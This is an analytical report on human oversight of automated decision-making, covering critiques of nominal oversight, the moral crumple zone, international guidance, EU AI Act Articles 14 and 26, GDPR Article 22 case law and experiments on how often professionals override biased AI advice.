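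The first premise combines an empirical claim about error rates with a value judgement about what rate is acceptable. Anyone can check the second by reading the policies. The third is an empirical claim about psychology and work. Green supports it with many experiments and some field studies, but acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The fifth is a value judgement that few people would reject.

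The claim about reassurance and blame is also empirical, and it has the weakest support. Green shows that officials cite oversight when they defend a system. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, then described it to critics as a mere "second opinion". But this does not show that the service would have given up the algorithm without that defense. An agency determined to save money might have bought the same software and had nobody check it. Settling the point would require comparing similar governments with and without an oversight requirement to see which adopted more bad systems.

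Green has another argument, which would hold even if overseers were excellent. Some critics object to police facial recognition, even if it is accurate, because it expands surveillance. Good oversight would make it harder for them to argue that the police should not have the technology at all. Requiring human review can also legitimise automation. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) about content moderation in European Union (EU) law observes that such a rule implies that everything before the review may be automated.

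### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the people who operate automated systems can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation. This reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had given them misleading instruments,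 and the managers had put up with a clogging problem for weeks.

Rules can build in this outcome. According to Elish, aviation authorities certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that definition, only the pilot can have failed when a handover goes wrong. A benefits office could produce the same effect by buying software under a contract that calls every output "advisory", because every wrong decision would then count as the caseworker's rather than the software's.

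Elish does not think this always happens. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident. The theory concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and a few chosen accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

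Green gives an example closer to office work. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. The same chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks such staff can still be held responsible, depending on whether they could reasonably have been expected to do the job. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways human oversight fails, finds that the causes are often outside the human's control and warns lawmakers against scapegoating.

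### Quasi-automation and the search for a role

The law can also reward nominal oversight. Many legal protections apply only to purely automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid them by adding someone who approves everything. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, called this arrangement "quasi-automation". In one case, software scores air passengers from booking records and social media data, and police officers decide whom to search. The officers are free to ignore a score, but European border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and Wagner thought it very unlikely that an officer would disregard a lead. Wagner based that judgement on conversations with people who know the field, which are weaker evidence than search records would be.

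The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has since taken up the term. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests a presumption of automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The deployer would treat the system as if it were acting alone and provide effective oversight accordingly. If this presumption were law, deployers would no longer benefit from adding a person to rubber-stamp decisions. The EDPS offers it as practical advice, not as an interpretation of existing law.

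Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, traced the problem to what they called the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a human to make up for it, forgetting that the combination has its own problems. For instance, a slow reviewer can hold up a fast system, and a rigid system leaves the reviewer little room for judgement. The three authors disagree with one another about how useful humans are in such systems, but agree that legislators should regulate the whole system, as they do with railways and nuclear reactors, and state what the human is for.

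"Humans in the Loop", by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists nine kinds of role for a human overseer, including correcting mistakes, protecting the dignity of the affected person, being accountable and slowing a process down. Most of Green's evidence concerns correction, which leaves a gap in his critique. An overseer who corrects nothing might still be worth having for one of the other roles, and most of the case for formal rights rests on those roles.

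### The case for a formal right

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, set out three ways oversight can make decisions fairer. It can correct errors and bias, give an affected person someone to hold responsible, and let the decision-maker show empathy. In their example, a teacher extends a deadline after learning that a failing student has been caring for siblings. An automated marking system that applied the same standard to everyone would have penalised the student.

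A formal right also gives people something to enforce. Suppose the caseworker's contract lets her reject any recommendation, and her union files a grievance because a quota of 90 claims a day makes that power unusable. Without that clause, the quota would only be bad management. A claimant's lawyer could likewise ask a court to look at the file, where five minutes of activity and no notes would suggest that nobody had reviewed the claim. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) emphasises complaints to regulators and rights to an explanation, which can turn a duty of oversight into a remedy. These arguments concern what a right makes possible and do not show how often unions or claimants succeed in using one.

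A rule's wording determines how much a claimant can enforce. If the rule requires only that a person take part, a click satisfies it and the claimant's lawyer has no case. If it requires "meaningful" participation, the lawyer has an argument, though an uncertain one. Green objects that nobody has defined "meaningful", but accepts that laws often use standards whose application depends on context. Courts have worked out what "reasonable care" means in this way, case by case.

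The dignity argument does not depend on accuracy. A claimant who loses her benefit may want a person to have read her file and listened to her, even if that person is no more likely than the software to be right. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. But this argument supports real review, even if it is not very accurate, much more than nominal oversight. A caseworker who accepts a score without reading the file has not listened to the claimant, and a letter implying otherwise would mislead her.

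Corrêa and colleagues tie responsibility to liability, which exists to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing. A caseworker could not compensate many claimants, and deterring her would achieve little if the quota caused the error. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, including the organisations that create AI products. The caseworker could then explain and correct the decision, while an organisation pays for the damage. This would keep most of what defenders want from a named human without blaming her for errors she had little control over.

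Finally, governments can strengthen a weak right later. In an example from Green's own survey, EU data protection law restricted "solely" automated decisions, and regulators later advised that a token human gesture would not avoid the restriction. Defenders can fairly say that without the first rule, regulators would have had nothing to interpret. However, a false sense of security could also reduce the pressure for a stronger rule, and Green notes that some regulators stopped asking for restrictions of this kind once the loophole was known.

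### When overrides should be discouraged

A third position is that the law already requires too much human involvement. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) contrasted the impulse to require a human in the loop with evidence that automation works well in health care, transport, public administration and other fields. On this view, a rule that protects people's power to override automated systems may let them make outcomes worse.

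Whether it does depends on the overrides. Let *q* be the share of overrides in which the system was in fact wrong, *H* the harm of letting a wrong output stand, and *h* the harm of overturning a right one. Overrides do more good than harm when

*q·H > (1 − q)·h*, or *q > h / (H + h)*

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, overrides are worthwhile only if more than half of them are right. If wrongly stopping a benefit does four times as much harm as wrongly paying one, the threshold falls to 20% for overrides that keep a benefit going and rises to 80% for overrides that stop one. In the earlier example with mistakes, 60 of the overseer's 174 overrides were right, or 34%. Her office should therefore welcome her overrides if they restore benefits and discourage them if they stop benefits.

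Lobel's argument therefore gets stronger as systems improve, but it better supports restricting particular kinds of override than removing the overseer. Green partly agrees. He would let a trustworthy algorithm do most or all of the work in decisions that need little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. UNESCO's Recommendation is less permissive, because it calls for humans to make the final determination in decisions that are hard to reverse, even if the algorithm is more accurate.

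### Proving that oversight works

Green rejects abandoning human oversight altogether and proposes "institutional oversight", which puts the burden of proof on the agency. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, incorrectly wrote that Green wanted to abandon it.

The agency first has to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system was. For the rest, Green asks how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

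| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Checking whether a claimant's income is above a limit takes little discretion, but deciding whether she concealed income on purpose takes a lot. Under Green's scheme, people should therefore make that second decision unless there is evidence that the software helps them.

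If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, then on practitioners in a laboratory, and monitoring it after adoption. The default assumption would be that oversight fails. The agency would publish its case, and an elected body or a public process would have to approve it before deployment.

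Walter made the narrower proposal, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, that the conformity assessment for high-risk systems should include tests of human oversight. The simplest test would compare outcomes under oversight with those that would have resulted without human intervention. An article in The Parliament Magazine makes a similar proposal and calls for randomised controlled trials.

The proposals differ on what should happen after a failed test. Walter would limit or prohibit the oversight, which could leave the system running alone. Under the proposal in The Parliament Magazine, a system would stay out of use if it has biases that oversight cannot prevent. Green would also keep an algorithm out of a joint process unless there is evidence that it improves human decisions. An office could pass Walter's test and fail Green's, or the reverse, because Walter's measures whether the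 caseworker improves on the software and Green's measures whether the software improves on the caseworker.

Another approach is based on institutionalised distrust, an idea from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government partly because elections, courts and divided powers guard against officials who may be incompetent or self-interested. Similarly, the benefits office could have a separate team recheck a sample of accepted recommendations, rotate its outside auditors, publish the results and give claimants an appeal. These measures can conflict. For example, rotation makes auditors harder to capture but gives them less time to learn how the system works.

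### Cost, testers and delay

Small agencies may not be able to afford a trial, but measuring an overseer's net effect on accuracy requires checking only the cases she overrides, because accepted outputs are the same with or without her. In the earlier example, a tester would have to establish the correct outcome in only 174 of the 10,000 files. The office could run the test before deployment on old claims whose correct outcome is known, provided that caseworkers had their usual five minutes for each. Finding out how many errors they missed would still require checking a sample of the outputs they accepted.

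In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) consider reliance on regulation and technical audits costly and unsustainable, and propose building people's capacity for oversight through education instead. They have not yet tested this proposal. Education would not give the caseworker more time or authority.

Deciding who should run the test is harder. A vendor wants its product to pass, and so does an agency that has already paid for it. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports that several industry professionals said people in oversight roles may put business interests ahead of ethical concerns. A vendor also does not know what quota each customer will set, so its test could show at most that oversight is possible under good conditions. The best arrangement is probably for the agency to run the test in its own workplace and for an outsider to check it. A regulator would need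 enough staff to check these tests, and a passing result would expire when the software or the workload changed.

Delay does harm if the system is better than what it would replace. If software would prevent 200 errors a year, delaying it for a six-month trial lets about 100 of them happen. Green would require the process only for uses whose stakes are above a certain threshold. An agency arguing against the delay cannot assume the software's benefit, because the trial is meant to find out whether there is one.

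### Public oversight in both arguments

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output, and he distinguishes it from public task forces and people's councils. UNESCO's term also covers "inclusive public oversight", so Green is criticising only part of UNESCO's principle, and the alternative he proposes is a form of public oversight. A government that accepted his whole argument could still follow the Recommendation by moving its effort from caseworkers' review of individual outputs to the decision to buy the software.

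Green's model for local government is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments that want surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the request. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to public comments. Either process seems unlikely to be "inclusive", because a vendor's representative can attend a council meeting more easily than a claimant with two jobs. Green concedes that strong public participation remains an open challenge.

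The individual rights that the defenders support could make up for some of what such meetings lack. A claimant who will never attend one may still complain about her own case if she knows that software scored it, and 50 similar complaints would give a regulator reason to investigate. The regulator can act on them only if it has the power to inspect the office.

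## What later international guidance and binding law require

UNESCO's Recommendation leaves an overseer's working conditions to governments and employers. The guidance and laws that followed differ in which conditions they cover and who must supply them. An overseer needs six things: the power to intervene, information about the output, the competence to judge it, the authority to act on her judgement, time, and protection from reprisal. Power depends on what the system and the formal rules allow, while authority depends on what her employer lets her do day to day.

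### Principles from the OECD and the United Nations

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The 2019 text asked for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", which the revision changed to human agency and oversight. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes the problems that oversight is meant to prevent as those "arising from uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". The list is not exhaustive, but it omits the caseworker's problem, since she uses the software exactly as intended and it gives her a wrong score. The revised principles also call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing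 undue harm. They cover the power to intervene but set no conditions for the person who would use it.

UNESCO has published tools for applying the Recommendation, including an Ethical Impact Assessment for public bodies that buy AI and a Readiness Assessment Methodology for governments. They can help a willing government find gaps, but both are voluntary, so a caseworker cannot enforce them against her employer.

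On 6 October 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. The legal scholar Yuval Shany writes in *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (Institute for Ethics in AI) that the preamble cites UNESCO's work among its sources and refers to promoting "appropriate safeguards, meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies". This wording is much softer than the requirement described in a Swiss news agency report, La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), that a human check every decision involving AI. The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, and its resolutions do not bind states.

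The UN human rights office made more concrete recommendations in a 2026 report. According to CADE's summary, *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, it recommended public registries of the AI systems that governments use, independent impact assessments, meaningful human oversight and a right to challenge AI-assisted decisions. It also called public procurement a major gap, because governments often buy systems from private companies under rules that may lack strong human rights standards. Procurement matters to the caseworker because the purchase contract could have required the software to show reasons for its scores.

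### The treaty that lost its oversight clause

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI. *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (Amoroso, 2025) traces how human oversight disappeared from the text. The first draft, from June 2022, contained a right to human review of decisions that AI systems made or substantially informed, if those decisions could affect people's rights. It also gave people a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human.

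Negotiators had removed the right to human review from the draft treaty by July 2023, and the option of dealing with a human by December. A bracketed reference to the importance of human review remained until the last round of negotiations. Article 15 of the final treaty requires only "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects human rights. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously urged ministers to restore human review, but they did not.

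The negotiators met behind closed doors, so the official record contains no explanation for the change. Amoroso cites press reports that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement, and critics who thought the negotiators made the concession to get non-European states to sign. The binding treaty has no equivalent to the provision in UNESCO's voluntary text that lets users effectively refuse to deal with a machine that imitates a person.

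Article 8 of the treaty does require a different kind of oversight, in the sense of audits, review boards and supervisory authorities. In effect, the treaty kept the public oversight in UNESCO's principle but not the individual oversight.

Human oversight of individual decisions still appears in the Explanatory Report, a commentary published with the treaty. Paragraph 103 gives it as an example of an effective safeguard, adding that the system should, where appropriate, respond to its human operator and that overseers should have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The commentary on Article 8 also says that outputs should be ones people can interpret and explain. Together these passages cover four of the six needs, leaving out time and protection. Amoroso similarly observes that the Report does not deal with the organisation around the overseer, even though time pressure,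 deference to superiors and punitive tracking of mistakes can discourage overrides.

The drafters stated that their Report is not an authoritative interpretation, and paragraph 103 uses the word "should". Under the Vienna Convention, which governs how states interpret treaties, a commentary that all the parties accept can still count as part of a treaty's context. Amoroso concludes that a court could use the Report to clarify the vague wording of Article 15 but not to derive a duty.

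Amoroso then argues that the duty exists anyway. The European Court of Human Rights holds that states must adopt effective rules to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights. AI systems make errors that people would not make, and a person can catch most of them or reduce the harm they cause. No technical safeguard can replace human judgement at present, so states must require human oversight.

The argument is weakest in claiming that a person can catch or soften most of the errors. Amoroso offers no figures for this, and Green's survey of oversight policies concluded nearly the opposite. The claim that machines cannot replace human judgement could also become outdated as AI systems improve. The argument works better as a case for a conditional duty. If a state relies on overseers to protect people's rights, it must give the overseers what they need to do so. Nominal oversight would not satisfy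 that duty, because it does not reduce risk.

The treaty does not yet bind anyone, because it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through its own AI Act, so what the duty requires in practice in the EU will largely depend on that law.

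### What data protection authorities ask of employers

Data protection authorities have gone into much more detail about the overseer's job. The Global Privacy Assembly, their worldwide association, adopted Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) in September 2025, with the US Federal Trade Commission abstaining. It lists considerations that may affect whether oversight is meaningful, and between them they cover all six needs:

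- **Agency.** The overseer has effective control and can act independently "without fear of repercussion".
- **Clarity of role.** She knows whether she is judging the system's decision, accepting or changing its recommendation, or treating its output as one input among many.
- **Knowledge.** She understands both the subject and the system's limits.
- **Resources.** She has sufficient time, a reasonable workload, usable information and colleagues to consult.
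- **Timing.** She can act before the decision affects anyone.
- **Evaluation.** Her employer judges her on whether she did the task diligently and does not judge her on how the decision turned out.

The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution is stricter on timing than the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, which accepts review either before or after a decision. For the claimant who faces eviction on Friday, a review the following week would be acceptable under the Report. The Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if a person can get help only after suffering the decision's effects.

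The rule on evaluation would free an overseer from blame for honest mistakes in either direction. In the earlier calculation with invented values, this lowered her threshold for overriding to 20%. But the resolution also calls for organisations to make overseers document their decisions, particularly rejections. If the paperwork for a rejection took her three units of effort instead of one, the threshold would rise again to 60%. Asking for an equally long note on every acceptance would remove the deterrent but leave her less time to read files.

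Even as guidance, the resolution has limited force. Its operative part urges organisations to appoint overseers with competence, training, resources and knowledge of the system, and to give them suitable interfaces. Freedom from fear of repercussion appears only in the list of considerations, which the authorities resolve to promote as a "common understanding". They also concede that meaningful oversight may be impossible when a system makes too many decisions too quickly, and suggest checking samples instead.

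In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS first asks for stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours, because it says careful work of any kind depends on them. Review time should depend on the task, since confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Training should include examples of the system's failures and how to respond to them. Operators can exercise control only if they do not fear "implicit or explicit consequences" for overriding the system. After a failure, the organisation should look for the root cause rather than blame the operator by default. If a controller misses an alert, for instance, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage.

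In May 2026 the same body turned this advice into a form for EU institutions to fill in. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether the task description explicitly mentions that the operator can override the system, and whether each operator has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight. The caseworker's quota of 90 claims is a minimum, so her office would have to replace it with a maximum, perhaps the 36 claims a day she has time to check properly.

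The checklist also includes a formal way to pause or halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal". That protection applies only to stopping the system, although the caseworker's usual problem is a single doubtful claim. The 2025 paper's passage on fear of consequences fills this gap because it covers overriding individual outputs. An institution that used only the checklist could protect the rare employee who halts the software but overlook those who reject individual outputs.

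Other items on the checklist could work against each other. Under the checklist, more than one person should independently review decisions with legal effects, such as a withdrawal of funds. Unless the office hires more staff, adding a second reviewer leaves each reviewer less time per file. The checklist also suggests override frequency as a performance measure and treats frequent intervention as a sign that a system is not fit for use. This would give a manager who wanted to keep the software a reason to discourage overrides. Measuring how many errors overseers detect, another of the checklist's suggestions, would make the problem harder to hide.

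Regularly auditing a sample of the decision logs would also help, and the checklist gives 10% as an example. In the earlier scenario, the overseer missed 440 wrong decisions out of 10,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 44 of them. Auditors who recognised even half of those would have good evidence that the review was missing errors.

None of this binds an employer in itself. The 2025 paper is only advice, and the EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool that does not establish compliance. Still, an employer that lacks workload limits and freedom from reprisal will find it harder to call them unreasonable now that an official body has described them as ordinary features of good oversight.

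### What the AI Act requires of providers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed binding law on human oversight of AI. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, education, policing and decisions about public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* first requires that these systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.

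The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, or identify them before sale and leave the deployer to carry them out. Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, always "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | The overseer must be able to | What this could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
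| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The provider tells caseworkers which kinds of claim the software often gets wrong |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training or a message on the screen warns against accepting scores too readily |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A score of 82 comes with an explanation of what it measures |
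| 14(4)(d) | Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A caseworker can reject one recommendation without switching off the software |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Someone can stop the software if it starts cutting off the wrong people |

Point (d) is the closest any of these texts comes to a legal right to refuse an output. Because it applies "in any particular situation", a system that allowed overrides only for listed reasons would probably fall short. But the duty is on the provider, who must supply a system that makes refusal possible. The caseworker gets no personal right against her employer, who could still discipline her for rejecting outputs too often, even if the system made rejecting them easy.

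What counts as a "safe state" under point (e) depends on the system. A factory robot is usually safe when it stops moving. But if stopping the benefits software also stopped every payment, the halt could do more harm than the fault. The office's safe state would presumably be one in which existing payments continue and staff decide new claims by hand. The office can manage this only if it has kept enough people who know how to decide claims.

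Point (b) has drawn the most specific criticism. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), questioned whether the law should require only awareness of the bias rather than regulate the risk itself. They also argued that the Act, by concentrating on providers, does not adequately address how the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. Whether awareness reduces the bias at all is an empirical question. Laux and Ruschemeier proposed that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to the current state of research, which would let the requirements improve without new legislation.

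### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" in Article 14(5) can affect how many false matches are confirmed. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, two reviewers who judge independently will both confirm a false match only 4% of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and tends to agree with it, the figure could be close to 20%. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person checks the first person's decision, from parallel review, in which neither knows what the other decided, and considers parallel review better at limiting the influence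 of the first judgement. Article 14(5) does not expressly prohibit showing the second reviewer the first one's conclusion, but doing so would be hard to reconcile with "separately".

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A country could therefore require two reviewers for a private company's system but only one for a system its police use.

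### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26 covers the workplace where the system is used. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Good software cannot supply competence or authority. If a caseworker needs a supervisor's signature each time she rejects the system's output, her office would have to explain why the supervisor is not the real overseer, and whether the supervisor reads the files.

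The Act does not mention workload or time per case, though "support" might include them. A union lawyer could argue that five minutes per claim is not the necessary support if a proper check takes more than twice as long. The office could reply that support means technical help and access to colleagues, and that Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The union's reading seems to fit Article 14's purpose of effective oversight better, but until a court or regulator decides, an employer can reasonably claim to be unsure what the Act requires.

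The provider's instructions could also set a binding limit on workload, because deployers must use high-risk systems in accordance with those instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. If a provider tested its fraud software with reviewers who had twelve minutes a claim, it could write that figure into the instructions, and a deployer that allowed five would be departing from them. But requiring twelve minutes makes a product look more expensive than a rival's, so few providers are likely to volunteer the figure unless regulators or technical standards call for it.

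Protection from reprisal is weaker still. The AI Act extends the EU's whistle-blower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. A caseworker could rely on those rules if she told the authorities that her office gave overseers no real authority. If she had reported no breach and her manager marked her down for rejecting too many scores, the Act would not protect her, though national employment law may.

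A company that breaches its duties as a deployer under Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its public authorities, so a benefits office might face a much smaller fine than a bank using the same software, or no fine at all.

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, found that EU law falls short on the quality of oversight and on the overseer's place in an organisation's governance. The second criticism is more serious for the caseworker because Article 26 of the AI Act requires her employer to give her authority but does not specify whom she reports to, who hears her concerns about the system as a whole, or what happens if the office ignores them.

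### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Most of these duties do not yet apply. The EU originally planned to apply them from August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and public benefits, and from August 2027 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed both dates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

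The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, so providers know what they will have to build. They can use the extra time to test whether reviewers catch errors under realistic workloads, though the Act does not require them to test with each customer's staff and quotas. In the meantime, a benefits office in the EU does not breach Article 14 or Article 26 by continuing to use a system that gives no reasons for its scores. But data protection law already applies, and it has had its own rule on human involvement since 2018.

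### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

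The right belongs to the affected person, but the word "solely" makes the overseer's working conditions legally relevant. If she takes no real part in the decision, it counts as solely automated and the restriction applies. In their 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities ruled out token gestures and said that meaningful oversight needs a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

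The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes a decision based solely on automated processing as one made without meaningful human intervention. The final guidance followed in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that it requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used. By that test, a caseworker who saw only the score and had no time to open the file would hardly count as intervening meaningfully, regardless of her job description.

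These interpretations come from regulators, and courts do not have to follow them. The EU's highest court has not defined "meaningful", but in December 2023 it closed one loophole in the restriction. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank refused to lend to her after receiving the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The EU court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, because the agency had not refused the loan and the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

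Under the judgment, how people use a score matters more than who formally signs the decision. A record showing that caseworkers at the benefits office accept nearly every recommendation could help a claimant argue that the office draws strongly on the software. It would not settle the case, because the court set no percentage. SCHUFA and the bank were also separate organisations, so a lawyer for an office that runs its own software would try to argue that its situation is different. The claimant's lawyer could reply that it would be odd if an office escaped the rule by doing the scoring itself.

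The United Kingdom has put the regulators' word "meaningful" into legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, but the Act sets no minimum time, training or authority for the person involved. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement, and could use that power either to require proper working conditions or to declare a brief check sufficient.

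The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. The EU in principle prohibits organisations from making significant decisions by automated means, with exceptions. The UK now allows most such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. UK organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. An employer in the UK therefore has less to lose by admitting that its overseer plays no real part. This might make some organisations more honest about nominal oversight, but it also gives them less reason to make it real.

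Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not take the software outside the AI Act. The Act lists software that evaluates people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, whether or not a caseworker makes the final decision. It exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, as fraud scoring does. The benefits office would therefore still have duties under the Act even if a caseworker signed the decision.

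### The requirements compared

Each table entry names who must meet the need, and "not stated" means that the text sets no such requirement for overseers. The GDPR row includes the 2018 guidelines and would be nearly empty without them.

| Text | Legal force | Power to intervene | Information | Competence | Authority | Time | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2024 | Voluntary | AI actors | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
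| Council of Europe Explanatory Report | Guidance on a treaty not yet in force | States | States | States | States | Not stated | Not stated |
| Global Privacy Assembly resolution | Voluntary | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| EDPS paper and checklist | Voluntary | Provider and deployer | Provider and deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding, but the guidelines are not | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Not stated | Not stated |
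| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider | Provider | Deployer | Deployer | Not stated, unless "support" includes it | Only for reporting breaches |

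## Experiments on whether people notice and override AI errors

The AI Act and the data protection guidelines assume that a competent person with authority over a system will catch at least some of its mistakes. Experiments can test this assumption directly because the researchers know which outputs are wrong, often having planted the errors themselves. Participants can also reject any output without asking a supervisor.

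### Hiring and lending with fair and discriminatory advice

One of the largest tests comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Human resources staff earned money for each correct sum by someone they hired, and bankers earned what one of their borrowers had repaid.

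About a third of the professionals chose alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI system, and a third had advice from a "generic" one. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the fair system ignored gender and nationality. Those with AI advice saw the grades their system gave each applicant, overall and for each characteristic. The researchers told them which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

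The warning seems to have made no difference. Participants followed the two systems equally often and rated them as equally fair. But neither system influenced them much. Even when the system recommended one applicant most strongly, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This cost them money. Bankers with the generic system chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, while the borrowers the system recommended would have repaid 120. Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance.

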